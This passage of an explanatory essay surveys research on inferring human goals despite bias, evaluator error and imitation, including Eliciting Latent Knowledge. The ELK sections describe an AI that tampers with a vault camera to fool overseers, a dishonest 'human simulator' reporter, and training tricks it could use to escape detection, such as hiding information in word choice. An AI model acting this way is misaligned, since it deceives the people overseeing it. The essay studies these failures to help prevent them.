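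With this measure, they found the exact condition under which the error from assuming a Boltzmann-rational planner is tolerable. Whatever the person wants, she must behave just as that planner would with a reward function slightly different from hers. If her quirks make her act like an unbiased chooser who values the dinner at 9.5, the AI infers 9.5, and the error does little harm. The short-sighted woman doesn't meet this condition, because she acts like an unbiased chooser who values it at 2.5.

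Few errors meet this condition for every possible reward function. A wrong α does, but even a slightly wrong discount factor does not. Suppose someone can go straight to a destination or stop on the way. We then add 900 to her reward for going to the stop and subtract 1,000 from her reward for the next leg. With a discount factor of 0.9, the changes cancel, since 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0, and she behaves as before. With a discount factor of 0.89, they add 10 to the value of stopping, which may make stopping the better route.

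So two people with a discount factor of 0.9, one with these extra rewards and one without, behave identically. An AI that assumes 0.89 must infer the same goals for both, even though their goals may call for different routes at 0.89. Larger offsetting rewards make the gap as wide as one likes. Skalse and Abate proved that however small the mismatch in the discount factor, the distance can still be 0.5 or more. The same is true when the AI is wrong about what the person believes her actions will lead to.

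They also proved that when a planner responds smoothly to rewards, as the Boltzmann-rational one does, even a small error in the observed behaviour can make the inferred rewards inaccurate. This is because someone who slightly likes an outcome acts almost the same as someone who slightly dislikes it. Requiring the rewards to be large does not solve this, because a large reward function can consist mostly of parts that cancel out.

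These are worst cases over all reward functions, and a single contrived pair is enough to break the guarantee. If the offsetting rewards could be no larger than 10, a mismatch of 0.01 in the discount factor would change the value of stopping by at most 0.1. The gridworld tests also gave much better results because only the value of one goal was unknown, so rewards could not cancel out. Limiting the reward functions an AI considers therefore seems a promising remedy, but Skalse and Abate note that the limited set must still contain the true one.

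### A known bias can help

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found that a perfectly rational person's goals are often harder to infer than an irrational person's. A rational driver who wants to merge between two cars may do so in the same way whether or not she cares much about speed. A short-sighted driver who cares about speed may swerve off the road to overtake, while one who doesn't will merge. An AI that knows the driver is short-sighted can therefore learn something from her driving about how much she cares about speed.

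Chan and colleagues simulated this with four possible reward functions and drivers who planned three, five or seven steps ahead. The behaviour of the driver who planned three steps ahead gave the AI about as much information as the answer to one yes-or-no question. The driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four reward functions, so the AI learned almost nothing.

Noise can be informative for a similar reason. The woman who takes the snack 82% of the time reveals how much more she values it than the alternative, whereas a perfectly consistent chooser would reveal only which option she preferred. Chan and colleagues proved that in some cases rational behaviour carries no information about the reward function, while Boltzmann-rational behaviour identifies it completely. In simulations on randomly generated tasks, they tested a range of biases, including optimism,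 short-sightedness and an exaggerated sense of control. All but one, which distorted how people perceived gains and losses, made inference more accurate than rational behaviour did, at some strength and with enough data.

The AI's inferences suffered far more from ignoring a person's bias than from the bias itself. When the AI treated a biased person as Boltzmann-rational, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored the person's behaviour and kept its initial guess. In many cases, assuming the right kind of bias at the wrong strength was good enough, as with the assumed discount factor of 0.6 in the dinner example. Even assuming the wrong mathematical form of short-sightedness was better than assuming none.

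All the people in these experiments were simulated, because inferences about real people are hard to check. As Chan and colleagues explain, a researcher would need to know what a real person wants, and would have to infer that from behaviour or reports that may be biased too.

### Learning the biases from data

Human biases are too numerous to list, so an obvious idea is to let the AI learn them. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and finishes late. An AI that accounts for people's tendency to underestimate how long tasks take can identify what went wrong. An AI that assumes the wrong bias might infer that the student enjoys writing late into the night, and delete the draft to let the student write it again.

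Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to play the part of the planner. It takes a map and a reward function and predicts what the person will do. Because any goal fits any behaviour if the planner is free to vary, they had to add assumptions. The first was that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, so one network could serve for all of them. They combined this with one of two others:

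- *Some goals are known.* The network learns the person's biases on tasks where the reward function is known. The researchers then freeze it and use it to infer the rewards on other tasks.
- *The person is close to optimal.* The network first learns to imitate a perfect planner on simulated tasks. It then adjusts to the person's behaviour while the AI infers the rewards.

The researchers tested these methods on simulated people with various biases who moved around 14-by-14 grids. They scored each method by how much of the available reward an AI would collect if it pursued the inferred goals.

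| How the network got its planner | Average share of the available reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed that people are optimal | 67.0% |
| Assumed that people are Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Learned it with some goals known | 89.5% |
| Learned it after starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learned it with neither aid | 2.6% |

Learning the biases helped, but only with one of the two extra assumptions. When the simulated person was optimal, the network with neither assumption learned almost nothing about what the person wanted, yet it correctly predicted 72.4% of the person's moves on new maps, compared with 63.6% for the network that started from an optimal planner.

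When the person was optimal, the AI collected 98.1% of the reward with an exact planning algorithm, about 11 percentage points more than with the neural network that learned from known goals. But when the same person's choices were noisy, the AI collected only 8.7% with the exact algorithm. Shah and colleagues concluded that a practical system would need a compromise between learning everything and assuming a specific bias. Their results come from the neural networks of 2019. Better networks might narrow the gap with exact planning, but they would not remove the need for extra assumptions.

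In a later interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Shah was more sympathetic to the Boltzmann-rational planner, because it gives every action some probability and better actions a higher one. He still expected it to treat systematic mistakes as things people want. Filan suggested creating tasks with known goals by paying people in lottery tickets, a method borrowed from economics. If someone maximises expected utility, two tickets are worth exactly twice as much to them as one, whatever they would do with the prize.

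*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) extends the idea of learning from known goals by training a system to map behaviour directly to a reward function, even when the behaviour is far from optimal. Researchers don't have to choose a bias in advance, but they do have to assume that someone can supply the correct rewards for the training examples, and that the behaviour in those examples resembles that of the people whose goals the system will later infer.

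### When people simplify the task

A person may plan sensibly for a simplified version of a task, which psychologists call a *construal*. In an example from *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that can only be reached through an unlocked building. Alice doesn't realise that she can walk through the building, so she goes to the restaurant. An AI that assumes she sees the same map as it does will conclude that she prefers fast food.

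The remedy is to infer her reward function R and her simplified picture of the task T̃ together. From her path ζ, the AI computes

P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃).

The last term, the prior plausibility of each combination, again has to come from outside the behaviour.

Rane and colleagues bound how much an AI can lose by ignoring construals. The bound grows with the largest reward and with the mismatch between the real task and the imagined one, and it contains the factor γ/(1 − γ)², which is 90 when γ is 0.9 and 9,900 when γ is 0.99. The bound is useful only for small misunderstandings. For a complete one, such as Alice wrongly thinking a door is locked, it exceeds the largest possible loss.

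Their simulations, which are more informative, used mazes with a pink goal, a yellow goal, and blocks that looked solid but had notches a walker could pass through. In the hardest scenario, a simulated walker preferred pink but ignored the notches, so she could reach the pink goal in only one of three mazes. An AI that inferred only rewards inferred with high confidence that she preferred yellow. An AI that also considered construals correctly inferred that she preferred pink, because she had gone to the pink goal in the one maze where she could see a way to reach it.

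The researchers then showed the same paths to 100 people. In the three easier scenarios, at least 98% correctly identified the walker's favourite goal, and in the hardest one 70% did. Across the four scenarios, people's answers had a correlation of 0.97 with those of the AI that considered construals and 0.76 with those of the other AI, though four points are very few for a correlation. The instructions told participants that walkers might not notice the notches, so the study shows that people can take a construal into account when they know what to look for, but not that they would think of it unprompted. An AI in a real city would also face far more possible misunderstandings than one kind of notch.

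### When an evaluator misjudges what the AI did

The people whose ratings train an AI can also be wrong about what it did. In one early experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes thought it had succeeded when it was only in front of the ball, and their approval rewarded the wrong behaviour. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose that the AI should treat the rating as a judgment of what the evaluator believed had happened, so that the approval would count in favour of grasping the ball.

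In their model, an evaluator thinks in terms of features and gives each one a weight. Her rating is the sum, over all features, of the weight multiplied by how strongly she *believes* the feature is present. In one of their examples, the evaluator misses a security vulnerability in computer code. The table uses their features, with invented ratings from an evaluator whose weights are −5 for a vulnerability, −2 for a syntax error, 1 for simplicity and 4 for validity.

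| Code | Vulnerability: real | Vulnerability: believed | Syntax errors | Simplicity | Validity | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Suppose the AI has ratings only for A to D. If it assumes that the evaluator sees everything, it can work out from A and C that validity is worth 4. It then finds that D also got 4 despite the vulnerability, and concludes that vulnerabilities don't matter to her. An AI that knows she missed the vulnerability in D recognises that none of her ratings reflect her opinion of vulnerabilities, so any weight would fit, even a positive one.

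Code E resolves the ambiguity because she notices its vulnerability. Her rating of −1 is 5 lower than validity alone would give, so the missing weight is −5. She is still wrong about D, but the AI can now correct for her error. Lang and Forré proved more generally that the ambiguity disappears if the combinations of features that evaluators believe they see are varied enough to reconstruct every combination that can occur.

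This requires the AI to know what the evaluator believes, which is difficult, so Lang and Forré relax the requirement. The AI can use a broader model of beliefs, as long as that model can represent every pairing of true values and ratings that the evaluator's actual beliefs allow. If the ratings still leave no ambiguity about the values under the broader model, the inferred values are correct. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of large AI systems, which seem to contain many human concepts in a form that simple linear translations can extract.

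The proposal is only theoretical so far, and a model that allows more possible beliefs needs more varied ratings to remove the ambiguity. Developers could start with cases where they planted the flaw themselves and can check whether evaluators noticed it. It is harder to know what evaluators believe about work that nobody can check, which is where an AI would most need to correct for their mistakes.

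## Theory: training an AI to answer or learn as a human would

An AI needs a theory of a person's mistakes to correct her judgement from outside. Several proposals try to avoid this need by training the AI to reach the conclusion she would reach herself, ideally with more time, better evidence or more background knowledge. Most of these proposals come from Christiano and people who worked with him. With all of them, a system that learns to match a person's conclusions may also match her errors, including those that nobody has noticed.

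### Defining a person by what goes in and what comes out

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to define a precise goal for a powerful AI without first saying what people value. *Indirect normativity* is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for specifying a goal by describing a process that would find it. Christiano's process starts with H, a mathematical description of one person's brain, and T, an imaginary computer with no limit on its speed or memory. The simulated person can use T and think for as long as she likes. She might make her surroundings pleasant, create simulated colleagues and spend centuries on ethics. She finally outputs a number that scores how the real world turns out, and the AI's goal is to maximize this number.

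The AI only has to reason about the likely result of the process, without running it, much as anyone can guess that a decent person would not end up giving torture a high score.

The description H comes from data, such as brain scans or a long record of what the person perceived and did. In a reply to the question *What is paul-boxing?*, Christiano described H as "the simplest model consistent with the observed input/output behavior". If this worked, it would give something close to the complete policy that the easy goal inference problem takes as its starting point, but it would not identify which of her actions were mistakes. Christiano proposes putting her in a situation where she should make fewer mistakes, then accepting what she decides. This is also a normative assumption, though a much shorter one than a list of human biases.

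*Hazards for formal specifications* (Christiano, 2011) had already raised the problem that the simplest model may not be a model of the person at all. The laws of physics might fit on a few pages and a person's position in the universe on a few lines, while a description of her brain might fill a library. The shortest program that reproduces her record might therefore simulate the whole universe and read off what she does. It would contain no separate model of her that anyone could move to a better environment. Alternatively, the shortest program might describe a world in which a more powerful agent is simulating her, and that agent could control the model's output by altering her surroundings.

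Even a correct definition might be useless to the AI. In the discussion of *formalizing value extrapolation*, Christiano's short account of the idea, one reader imagined replacing the brain data with a cryptographic hash, a code that is easy to calculate from the data but practically impossible to reverse. The definition would then begin by searching all possible data for the set that matches the code. It would pick out the same person, and people could still be confident that she would reject torture, but the AI could not work this out from the definition. Christiano hoped that an AI as capable as people could learn what it needed by watching or asking them. He later listed this problem among the main weaknesses of the 2012 definition, along with its reliance on hypothetical people whose lives are very unlike real ones.

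Those unusual lives could change what the person values. Christiano accepted that she would soon realise her situation was hypothetical, and might then change her view of how much hypothetical people matter. Another reader pointed out that if she turned out to be selfish, she could direct the AI to benefit the simulated people and neglect the living ones.

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, a blog post from 2023, adds that decisions about the simulation that seem technical are also ethical. Hunger makes people less generous and less clear-headed, so the designers might leave it out. But knowing what hunger is like may also be part of why people care about one another. The designers would have to decide whether to simulate hunger, whose brain to use, at what age, and for how long.

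*Extrapolating values without outsourcing* objects more broadly that the proposal leaves the actual work to imaginary researchers. It suggests instead that people study how humans make decisions and then work out how to improve on those decisions by human standards. One reply was that nobody yet had a workable way to tackle that problem directly. Both points seem fair. Christiano himself wrote that he did not consider the definition adequate, but that it was the first precise goal he knew of that would not obviously lead to terrible results.

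*Humans consulting HCH* describes a person who answers a question with the help of a machine that perfectly imitates what she would say if someone asked her something else. The imitated person has such a machine too, and so on without end. Someone judging a bridge design could ask one imitation of herself about the steel and another about the soil, and each could pass on parts of its question. This process may be a better model of careful human judgement than one person working alone. But it assumes perfect imitation, whereas developers would have to train the machine on a limited number of human answers.

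### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) shows what can go wrong when people judge an AI's proposed actions by the camera footage it predicts. In its example, an AI operates a building full of machinery that protects a diamond. One part of the AI, the *predictor*, takes a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the security camera will show. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, and the AI searches for actions that lead to footage they will approve.

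Most possible action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. Some replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, but the footage still looks fine. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering, so the information people need is inside the AI. The problem of getting it out is called *eliciting latent knowledge*. Developers could add a *reporter*, a network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" But they can train it only on cases where they know the answer.

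Christiano wrote down two rules that the reporter might learn. Let ω stand for the actions and the footage, and q for a question about them. In slightly simplified notation, the rules are

HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | ω))

IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | ω)))

In the first rule, s is a possible course of events as a person would describe it, and P(s | ω) is how likely she finds it after seeing ω. In the second, s′ and P′ are the AI's own versions of these, and s′ may involve concepts that people lack. The function c translates the AI's description into the person's. "Answer" turns a set of beliefs in human terms into a reply.

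Suppose a guard expects that out of 1,000 nights, the diamond will stay safe on 900, a thief will take it in plain view on 99, and a thief will take it behind a hacked camera on 1. One night the footage shows the diamond. That excludes the 99 open thefts and leaves odds of 900 to 1, so she is 99.9% sure the diamond is safe. The AI has the same footage, but it can also follow what the actions did to the camera's software, and it puts the chance of a hack at 99%. The AI's description might list the contents of every point in space. The translation c then only has to check whether the diamond's position is inside the vault, in a thief's bag or somewhere else.

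| What happened | HumanAnswer: is it there? | IntendedAnswer: is it there? | Can developers label it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touched the diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief took it on camera | No | No | Yes |
| A thief clumsily covered the lens, then took it | No | No | Yes |
| A thief hacked the camera invisibly, then took it | Yes | No | No |

Christiano and colleagues call a reporter that follows the first rule a *human simulator* and one that follows the second a *direct translator*. The two agree on every case that developers can label correctly, so more such cases cannot distinguish them. If the guard mislabels even a few, the human simulator fits the data better because it reproduces her mistakes. A human simulator would not protect against tampering, since it would give a good report on any plan that fooled her.

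### Why better data and simple penalties may not help

Developers could try to label harder cases by having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool her colleagues and then say what she did. Suppose the camera has 100 software flaws that a person could find. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42 and uses flaw 9, while an observer checks flaws 12, 17 and 90 and notices nothing. A reporter that copies this observer gets the case wrong, but one that imitates a more thorough observer, who checks all 100 flaws, gets it right. Even the second reporter would miss an attack based on physics that no person understands.

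AI assistants could teach people the missing physics. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this teaching would always keep up with what the predictor learns, because training a network to predict something may take much less computing power than finding an explanation that people can follow. They compare predicting how a protein folds with explaining why it folds that way. If finding the explanations takes too much computing power, the predictor will represent some things that even people with good AI assistants don't know about, and the reporter could learn to imitate those people.

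If the data cannot separate the two reporters, the training process could penalise the undesirable one for some other property, such as complexity. This would favour the translator only if it is simpler than the human simulator. The simulator has to contain a person's whole picture of the world and a method for drawing conclusions from it, whereas the translator needs only the links between that picture and the predictor's. But the translation can grow with the predictor, while the human picture stays the same size. Counting the people in the room is easy if the predictor represents it as solid objects, but takes more and more steps if the predictor represents it as molecules, atoms or fields, and the translation may eventually become longer than the human simulator.

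The comparison also depends on what the two reporters can reuse from the predictor. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* notes that an honest reporter has to understand the question, while a system that predicts a person's reply can treat the question as a string of characters to look up. This seems to make honesty more demanding, but any predictor that models people well must already represent a great deal about language, and an honest reporter may be able to reuse those representations.

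Penalizing computing time has a similar appeal, because a human simulator has to compute what the person would conclude, while a translator can look up what the predictor has already computed. This advantage disappears if the person's conclusions are easy to compute and the predictor is enormous. If the predictor has 10 trillion variables, just finding the relevant ones could take longer than simulating the guard. Very hard problems, such as breaking a code, would not necessarily help, because both reporters might fail to solve them. Christiano and colleagues still considered this approach more promising than penalizing complexity, and could not rule out that well-chosen training questions would make translation reliably faster.

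Another penalty would discourage the reporter from looking at late stages of the prediction. This is meant to favor a translator, which can answer as soon as the predictor has represented the theft, over a human simulator, which has to wait for the footage. But a competent thief may hack the camera before deciding whether to take the diamond. At that point it is already clear that the guard will believe the diamond is safe, but not whether she will be right. A reporter penalized for looking further could stop there and answer "yes".

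These counterexamples all come from a deliberately harsh method, in which one researcher proposes a training strategy and another looks for any possible situation, however unlikely, where it would fail. They therefore show only that training could produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues found it plausible that direct translation would be the natural solution for a real network, but they had no argument that it would be. A developer who relied on it could not check the answers in the cases that matter.

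### What a public competition added

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano and Xu worked, offered prizes for solutions. ARC's *ELK prize results* reports that it received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 in 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions. Most entries explored approaches that ARC had already considered. For each main group of proposals, ARC described a way that training could still produce a dishonest reporter.

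| Proposal | How a dishonest reporter could survive |
|---|---|
| Reward answers that differ between a safe diamond and a hidden theft | Use the predictor's state as a source of random numbers, and describe a random situation that fits the footage |
| Reward answers that are useful to another AI | Encode information in the choice of words, or in answers that people cannot check |
| Penalise reporters that resemble a model of human behaviour | Scramble the human simulator so that the resemblance is hard to detect |
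| Show the reporter only a random part of the predictor | Rely on human simulation needing fewer parts than translation |
| Improve the predictor in small steps and update the reporter each time | Translate the old parts, and simulate a person for any new way of making predictions |

One of the prize-winning ideas used the fact that a human simulator's answers can change abruptly. Suppose a thief commits ten thefts, each time raising a screen in front of the camera, which takes one second the first time, half a second the next, and so on. By the tenth theft, the screen goes up between two frames of the video, so nobody watching can notice it. A direct translator reports all ten thefts, but a human simulator reports nine and then answers that the diamond is safe, although the situation has hardly changed.

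Penalising such jumps would work if small changes in the world always corresponded to small changes in the predictor's internal state, but they may not. If the predictor stores its beliefs as something like sentences, inserting the word "not" barely changes its state but describes a very different world. A direct translator's answers would then jump too, and the penalty might fall on it more heavily.

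The competition showed that some dishonest reporters need favourable circumstances. One group of entries would compress the predictor's state until it could still answer questions about the world but no longer reproduce the footage. ARC's counterexample is a compressor that simulates the person's beliefs and stores them. ARC was unsure whether this was computationally feasible, since the simplest version would have to list every possible world. In practice, it expected honest translation in some places and imitation in others. That would be an improvement, but users would need to know which answers were honestly translated and which were imitated.

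### Learning the prior

The proposals so far let a neural network decide how to extend human answers to new cases. Christiano's idea of *learning the prior* gives that decision to people. A *prior* is how plausible someone finds a claim before seeing the data. Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, explains the method with photographs of dogs.

Suppose people have a set of labelled photographs in which every husky happens to be on snow, and they want to label a second set in which some huskies are on grass. They know what dogs are, but not what a husky looks like. A network could learn from the first set that a husky is a fluffy dog resembling a wolf, or that a photograph shows a husky if its lower half is white. Both rules fit the labels, and ordinary training does not guarantee that the network learns the sensible one.

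In imitative generalisation, the computer instead searches for a text z, a set of written instructions that people can use to label photographs. It looks for the text that maximises

log P_H(z) + Σ log P_H(y | x, z)

P_H stands for human judgement. The first term measures how plausible people find the instructions. The second measures how likely people would find the correct label y for each photograph x if they took the instructions as true, added up over all the labelled photographs. The table applies this to 100 photographs of huskies on snow, using invented probabilities.

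| Instructions for recognising a husky | Plausibility | Probability given to each correct label | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf | 1 in 1,000 | 95% | −6.9 − 5.1 = −12.0 |
| Any photograph with a white lower half | 1 in 1,000,000 | 95% | −13.8 − 5.1 = −18.9 |
| A small dog with short hair | 1 in 1,000 | 5% | −6.9 − 299.6 = −306.5 |

The data rule out the third text, and people use common sense to choose between the other two. They then use the chosen text to label a random sample of photographs from the second set, including huskies on grass. A network trained to imitate those labels then labels the rest. Because the sample is random, the network never has to extend its rule to an unfamiliar kind of photograph.

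The search has to score far more texts than people could read, so other networks learn to imitate the human judgements in both terms of the formula. People train these networks by comparing pairs of texts or labels, which is easier than stating probabilities. As the search moves on to new texts, people judge some of those too, and the networks learn from these judgements.

Buying a book would be simpler for dogs, but the method is meant for subjects where the data are too extensive or complicated for anyone to learn from directly, such as forecasting from billions of past events. In those cases, the text could contain general principles, estimates and statements of uncertainty.

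Imitative generalisation also avoids a weakness of asking an AI to explain its predictions. Nothing ensures that an AI's explanation, however convincing, describes how it made the prediction. In imitative generalisation, people make the predictions from the text z, so z gets a low score if it doesn't contain the relevant knowledge.

### When the background is too large to judge

To compete with a large neural network, z would have to contain about as much knowledge as the network does. Christiano imagined z as a library, perhaps trillions of words long, that another AI would produce a piece at a time on request. Using this library to make one prediction seems manageable, because two AI systems could debate what z implies about a photograph and cite the few relevant passages. The person would not need to read the section on other breeds.

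Judging whether the whole library is plausible is much harder, because its claims depend on one another. Suppose it contains 1,000 claims and a person finds each of them 99% likely. If the claims are independent, the chance that all of them are true is about 1 in 23,000. If they all follow from a single assumption, that chance is 99%. These two chances differ by about 10 points on the scale in the table, more than the 6.9 points that separated the wolf from the white pixels. A person who sees one claim at a time cannot tell which case applies.

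One reply is that the search only requires the person to judge whether a change makes the library more or less plausible, not to calculate its plausibility. AI assistants could point out the other passages that the change affects. Christiano also suggested that the assistants would have a reason to read every part during training, because showing that a passage is unnecessary would lower the score. This should make a strange passage less likely to go unread until someone relies on it.

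The AI researcher Geoffrey Irving, who worked on what he calls the *smooth* prior, doubts that such help removes the problem. Much of what a network learns is statistical, and he does not see how anyone could present it to people without a simplifying assumption, such as that only a few things interact at a time. This would smooth over patterns that appear only when many things are considered together. For example, suppose a staircase light has a switch at each end. Someone who records only two of the three, whether one switch and the light or both switches, will find no connection between them. Someone who records all three will find that the two switches together determine whether the light is on, because each switch reverses the effect of the other.

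Irving sees two ways to remain safe. The simplified picture might be so accurate that what it leaves out doesn't matter, or the AI might have to act only on knowledge people can interpret. The second option would require solving the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which imitative generalisation was supposed to help with.

Barnes considers making z a neural network instead of a text, with notes on what its parts do, such as "this neuron detects dog ears". People could then rely on the network's vision without putting it into words. The notes might be wrong. For example, a network whose snow detector was labelled "husky detector" would fit the original photographs perfectly well. But people could see that ears, tail and coat had no influence on that detector, and give the network and its notes a low plausibility. Christiano and Irving both came to think that z would have to look much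 like the weights of a network. In that case the method depends on progress in *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside neural networks. It is unclear whether people could understand the notes for some networks, such as one that predicts how proteins fold.

Christiano and colleagues add that the best z might describe the vault without mentioning diamonds, in entirely unfamiliar terms that predict the footage better than any human concepts do. People could use it to predict what the camera will show, but it would not help them tell whether the diamond was there. They would need a translation c from the new terms into their own, and a reporter trained to translate could turn out to be a human simulator.

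### Is imitation a safe target?

One argument for imitation is that a trustworthy person would not do anything catastrophic when answering a question, so a system that answers as she would won't either. Its mistakes would be of a familiar kind and size. Developers could also measure how good the imitation is by asking the person a random sample of questions and comparing her answers with the system's.

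A random sample measures average quality and can easily miss rare failures. Suppose a system gives a disastrous answer to one question in 10,000 on average, and developers check 1,000 answers before using it for 10,000 more. The check has about a 10% chance of revealing the problem, while the chance of at least one disaster in use is about 63%. Christiano accepted this objection when a reader raised it against learning the prior, and said that developers would need additional methods to find rare failures. He still saw an advantage, because without trustworthy human answers for comparison, developers could not recognise a bad answer even if they found one.

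Imitation also limits what the system can do. Christiano noted that forecasts from the basic version of learning the prior would be worse than those of a person who had practised on the data for years. Attempts to overcome this limit give the imitated person centuries to think or a chain of copies to consult, but that puts her in circumstances where no one has reason to trust her.

The safety argument is weakest when the imitation judges the plans of another system. If one plan in 100,000 would fool the guard, she will rarely meet such a plan by chance. But a planner that considers a million plans will find about ten that would fool her. It may well choose one of these, because a hacked camera can make the diamond look safer than any real security system could. An accurate imitation of the guard would approve that plan, just as she would.

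## Experiments that fit models of reasoning to people's choices

A system that imitates a person may reach her answers by steps she never takes. To recover the steps a person does take, researchers usually start with a limited family of procedures that people could plausibly use, such as counting the points in each option's favour or planning only a few moves ahead. They find the procedure that best fits some of one person's choices, then test how well it predicts that person's other choices. The test must use choices that were left out of the fitting, because a flexible model can fit any past record, including accidental choices.

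The restriction is an assumption, and much of the inference depends on it. It rules out the theory's absurd planners before any data are collected, but it would also rule out a real person's method if nobody had thought of it.

### Choosing between two kidney patients

Cousins and colleagues used this approach to model how people decide which of two patients should get a kidney. In the first stage of their model, the decision-maker edits each feature of a patient, for instance by giving each extra year of life a little less weight than the one before. In the second stage, she combines the edited features and compares the patients.

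The model follows from a few conditions, or *axioms*, on H(x₁, x₂), the probability that she chooses patient x₁ over patient x₂:

- The order in which the patients appear makes no difference.
- Her choices between A and B and between B and C determine how she would choose between A and C.
- For any patient and any probability, there is some other patient against whom she would choose the first with that probability.
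- The effects of changing two features combine predictably. Anyone who knows how an extra dependant shifts her choice, and how an extra decade of life does, can work out the effect of both together.

From the first three conditions, Cousins and colleagues proved that her choices must take the form

H(x₁, x₂) = σ(h(x₁) − h(x₂)),

where h gives each patient a score and σ is an S-shaped function that turns the difference between two scores into a probability. Suppose σ is the common logistic function, σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)). If A scores one point more than B, and B one point more than C, she chooses A over B 73% of the time and A over C 88% of the time. The fourth condition makes h a sum with one term for each feature, and these terms are the editing rules. A weaker version of it lets one feature change how the others count, so that extra years might matter only for patients without dependants.

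If every term is a straight line, the model becomes logistic regression, a standard statistical method. Cousins and colleagues allow any curve that only rises or only falls, including a sudden step. They accept that people sometimes break the conditions, for instance by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. So their model may be closer to how someone would like to decide than to how she does.

The data came from two earlier studies, in which people judged 60 pairs of patients a day for 10 days. Study One had 15 participants, who were told about each patient's dependants, decades of life gained, daily alcoholic drinks and past crimes. Study Two had 40 participants and used five features, including years on the waiting list and obesity. Cousins and colleagues dropped repeated pairs and sessions in which someone failed an attention check, which left an average of about 383 choices per person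 in Study One and 330 in Study Two. They fitted a separate model to each person on 70% of the choices, tested it on the rest, and repeated this with 20 random splits. They also simulated five decision-makers, each making 1,000 comparisons, who followed rules that people had described in interviews.

| Model | Study One | Study Two | Simulated deciders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
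| Logistic regression | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Small neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Drift-diffusion model, which also uses response times | 89% | 88% | not run |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

In Study One, logistic regression predicted unseen choices with the same accuracy as the two-stage model, and in Study Two it was one percentage point less accurate. The standard deviations were 5 or 6 points. Accuracy therefore cannot show whether participants used thresholds or weighed every feature in proportion to its size.

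Study One was likely to produce a tie because each feature had only three possible values. A rule based only on whether a patient has any dependants gives scores of 0, 1 and 1 for zero, one and two dependants. A straight line through the same endpoints gives 0, 0.5 and 1. The two differ only for patients with one dependant, and even then they usually predict the same choice unless the patients' scores are otherwise close.

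Similar ties occur with other models and tasks. In *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a language model in three ways to predict people's choices between gambles. The three versions had statistically indistinguishable errors, although only one wrote out reasons before predicting.

### One participant and one simulated decider

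The case for the two-stage model therefore depends on what its curves show. For participant P4 in Study One, dependants and drinking mattered most and past crimes hardly at all. The step from zero dependants to one counted for much more than the step from one to two. Extra decades of life mattered only if the patient had no dependants.

Logistic regression found which features mattered most to P4 but missed the threshold and the interaction between dependants and years. A decision tree found both but did not show that crimes were mostly irrelevant. The two-stage model predicted 78% of P4's unseen choices, logistic regression 76% and the tree 70%. The two-point advantage over logistic regression amounts to about two of the roughly 115 choices in each test, which is weak evidence that P4 thinks in thresholds. The curve also does not show whether P4 values a second dependant less than the first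 or just takes a shortcut when counting.

Cousins and colleagues could check the curves against the simulated deciders' actual rules. The decider DM1 gives one point to the patient who would gain more years of life, one to each patient with any dependants and one to each patient who has waited more than six years. DM1 then adds random noise to the difference in points and picks the patient who comes out ahead. The two-stage model's curves rose at one dependant and at six years of waiting, as they should. Logistic regression cannot show these jumps because it fits only straight lines.

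The two-stage model predicted 76% of DM1's choices correctly, logistic regression 74% and the decision tree 68%. Noise in DM1's choices limits any model's accuracy. When two patients tie on points, DM1 chooses at random, and when one leads by a single point, DM1 picks that patient 84% of the time. If half of all patients had dependants, half had waited more than six years and no two would gain the same number of years, even a model that used DM1's exact rule would predict only about 80% of the choices correctly.

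### What recovering a known rule proves

The method recovered DM1's thresholds, which shows that it can find a rule of this kind when a decider uses one. Without this result, a threshold in P4's curve might be an accident of the fitting procedure. But the result does not show that P4 uses such a rule. Cousins and colleagues took the simulated rules from the same interviews that helped motivate their family of models, so the models were likely to fit those rules. The simulated deciders also made about three times as many comparisons as the real participants, and each followed the same rule throughout.

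A harder test uses a rule that the family cannot express. The simulated decider DM5 counts the features that favour each patient and chooses the patient with the higher count. In one example, three invented patients have equal criminal records.

| Patient | Years gained | Dependants | Years waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

DM5 chooses A over B because A is ahead on years gained and years waiting. It chooses B over C for years gained and dependants, and C over A for dependants and years waiting. No set of scores can reproduce these choices, since A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. DM5 was the only simulated decider for whom the two-stage model did not beat both logistic regression and the neural network. Yet the fitting procedure still produced a curve for each feature, and a researcher could not tell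 from the curves that DM5 never scores patients.

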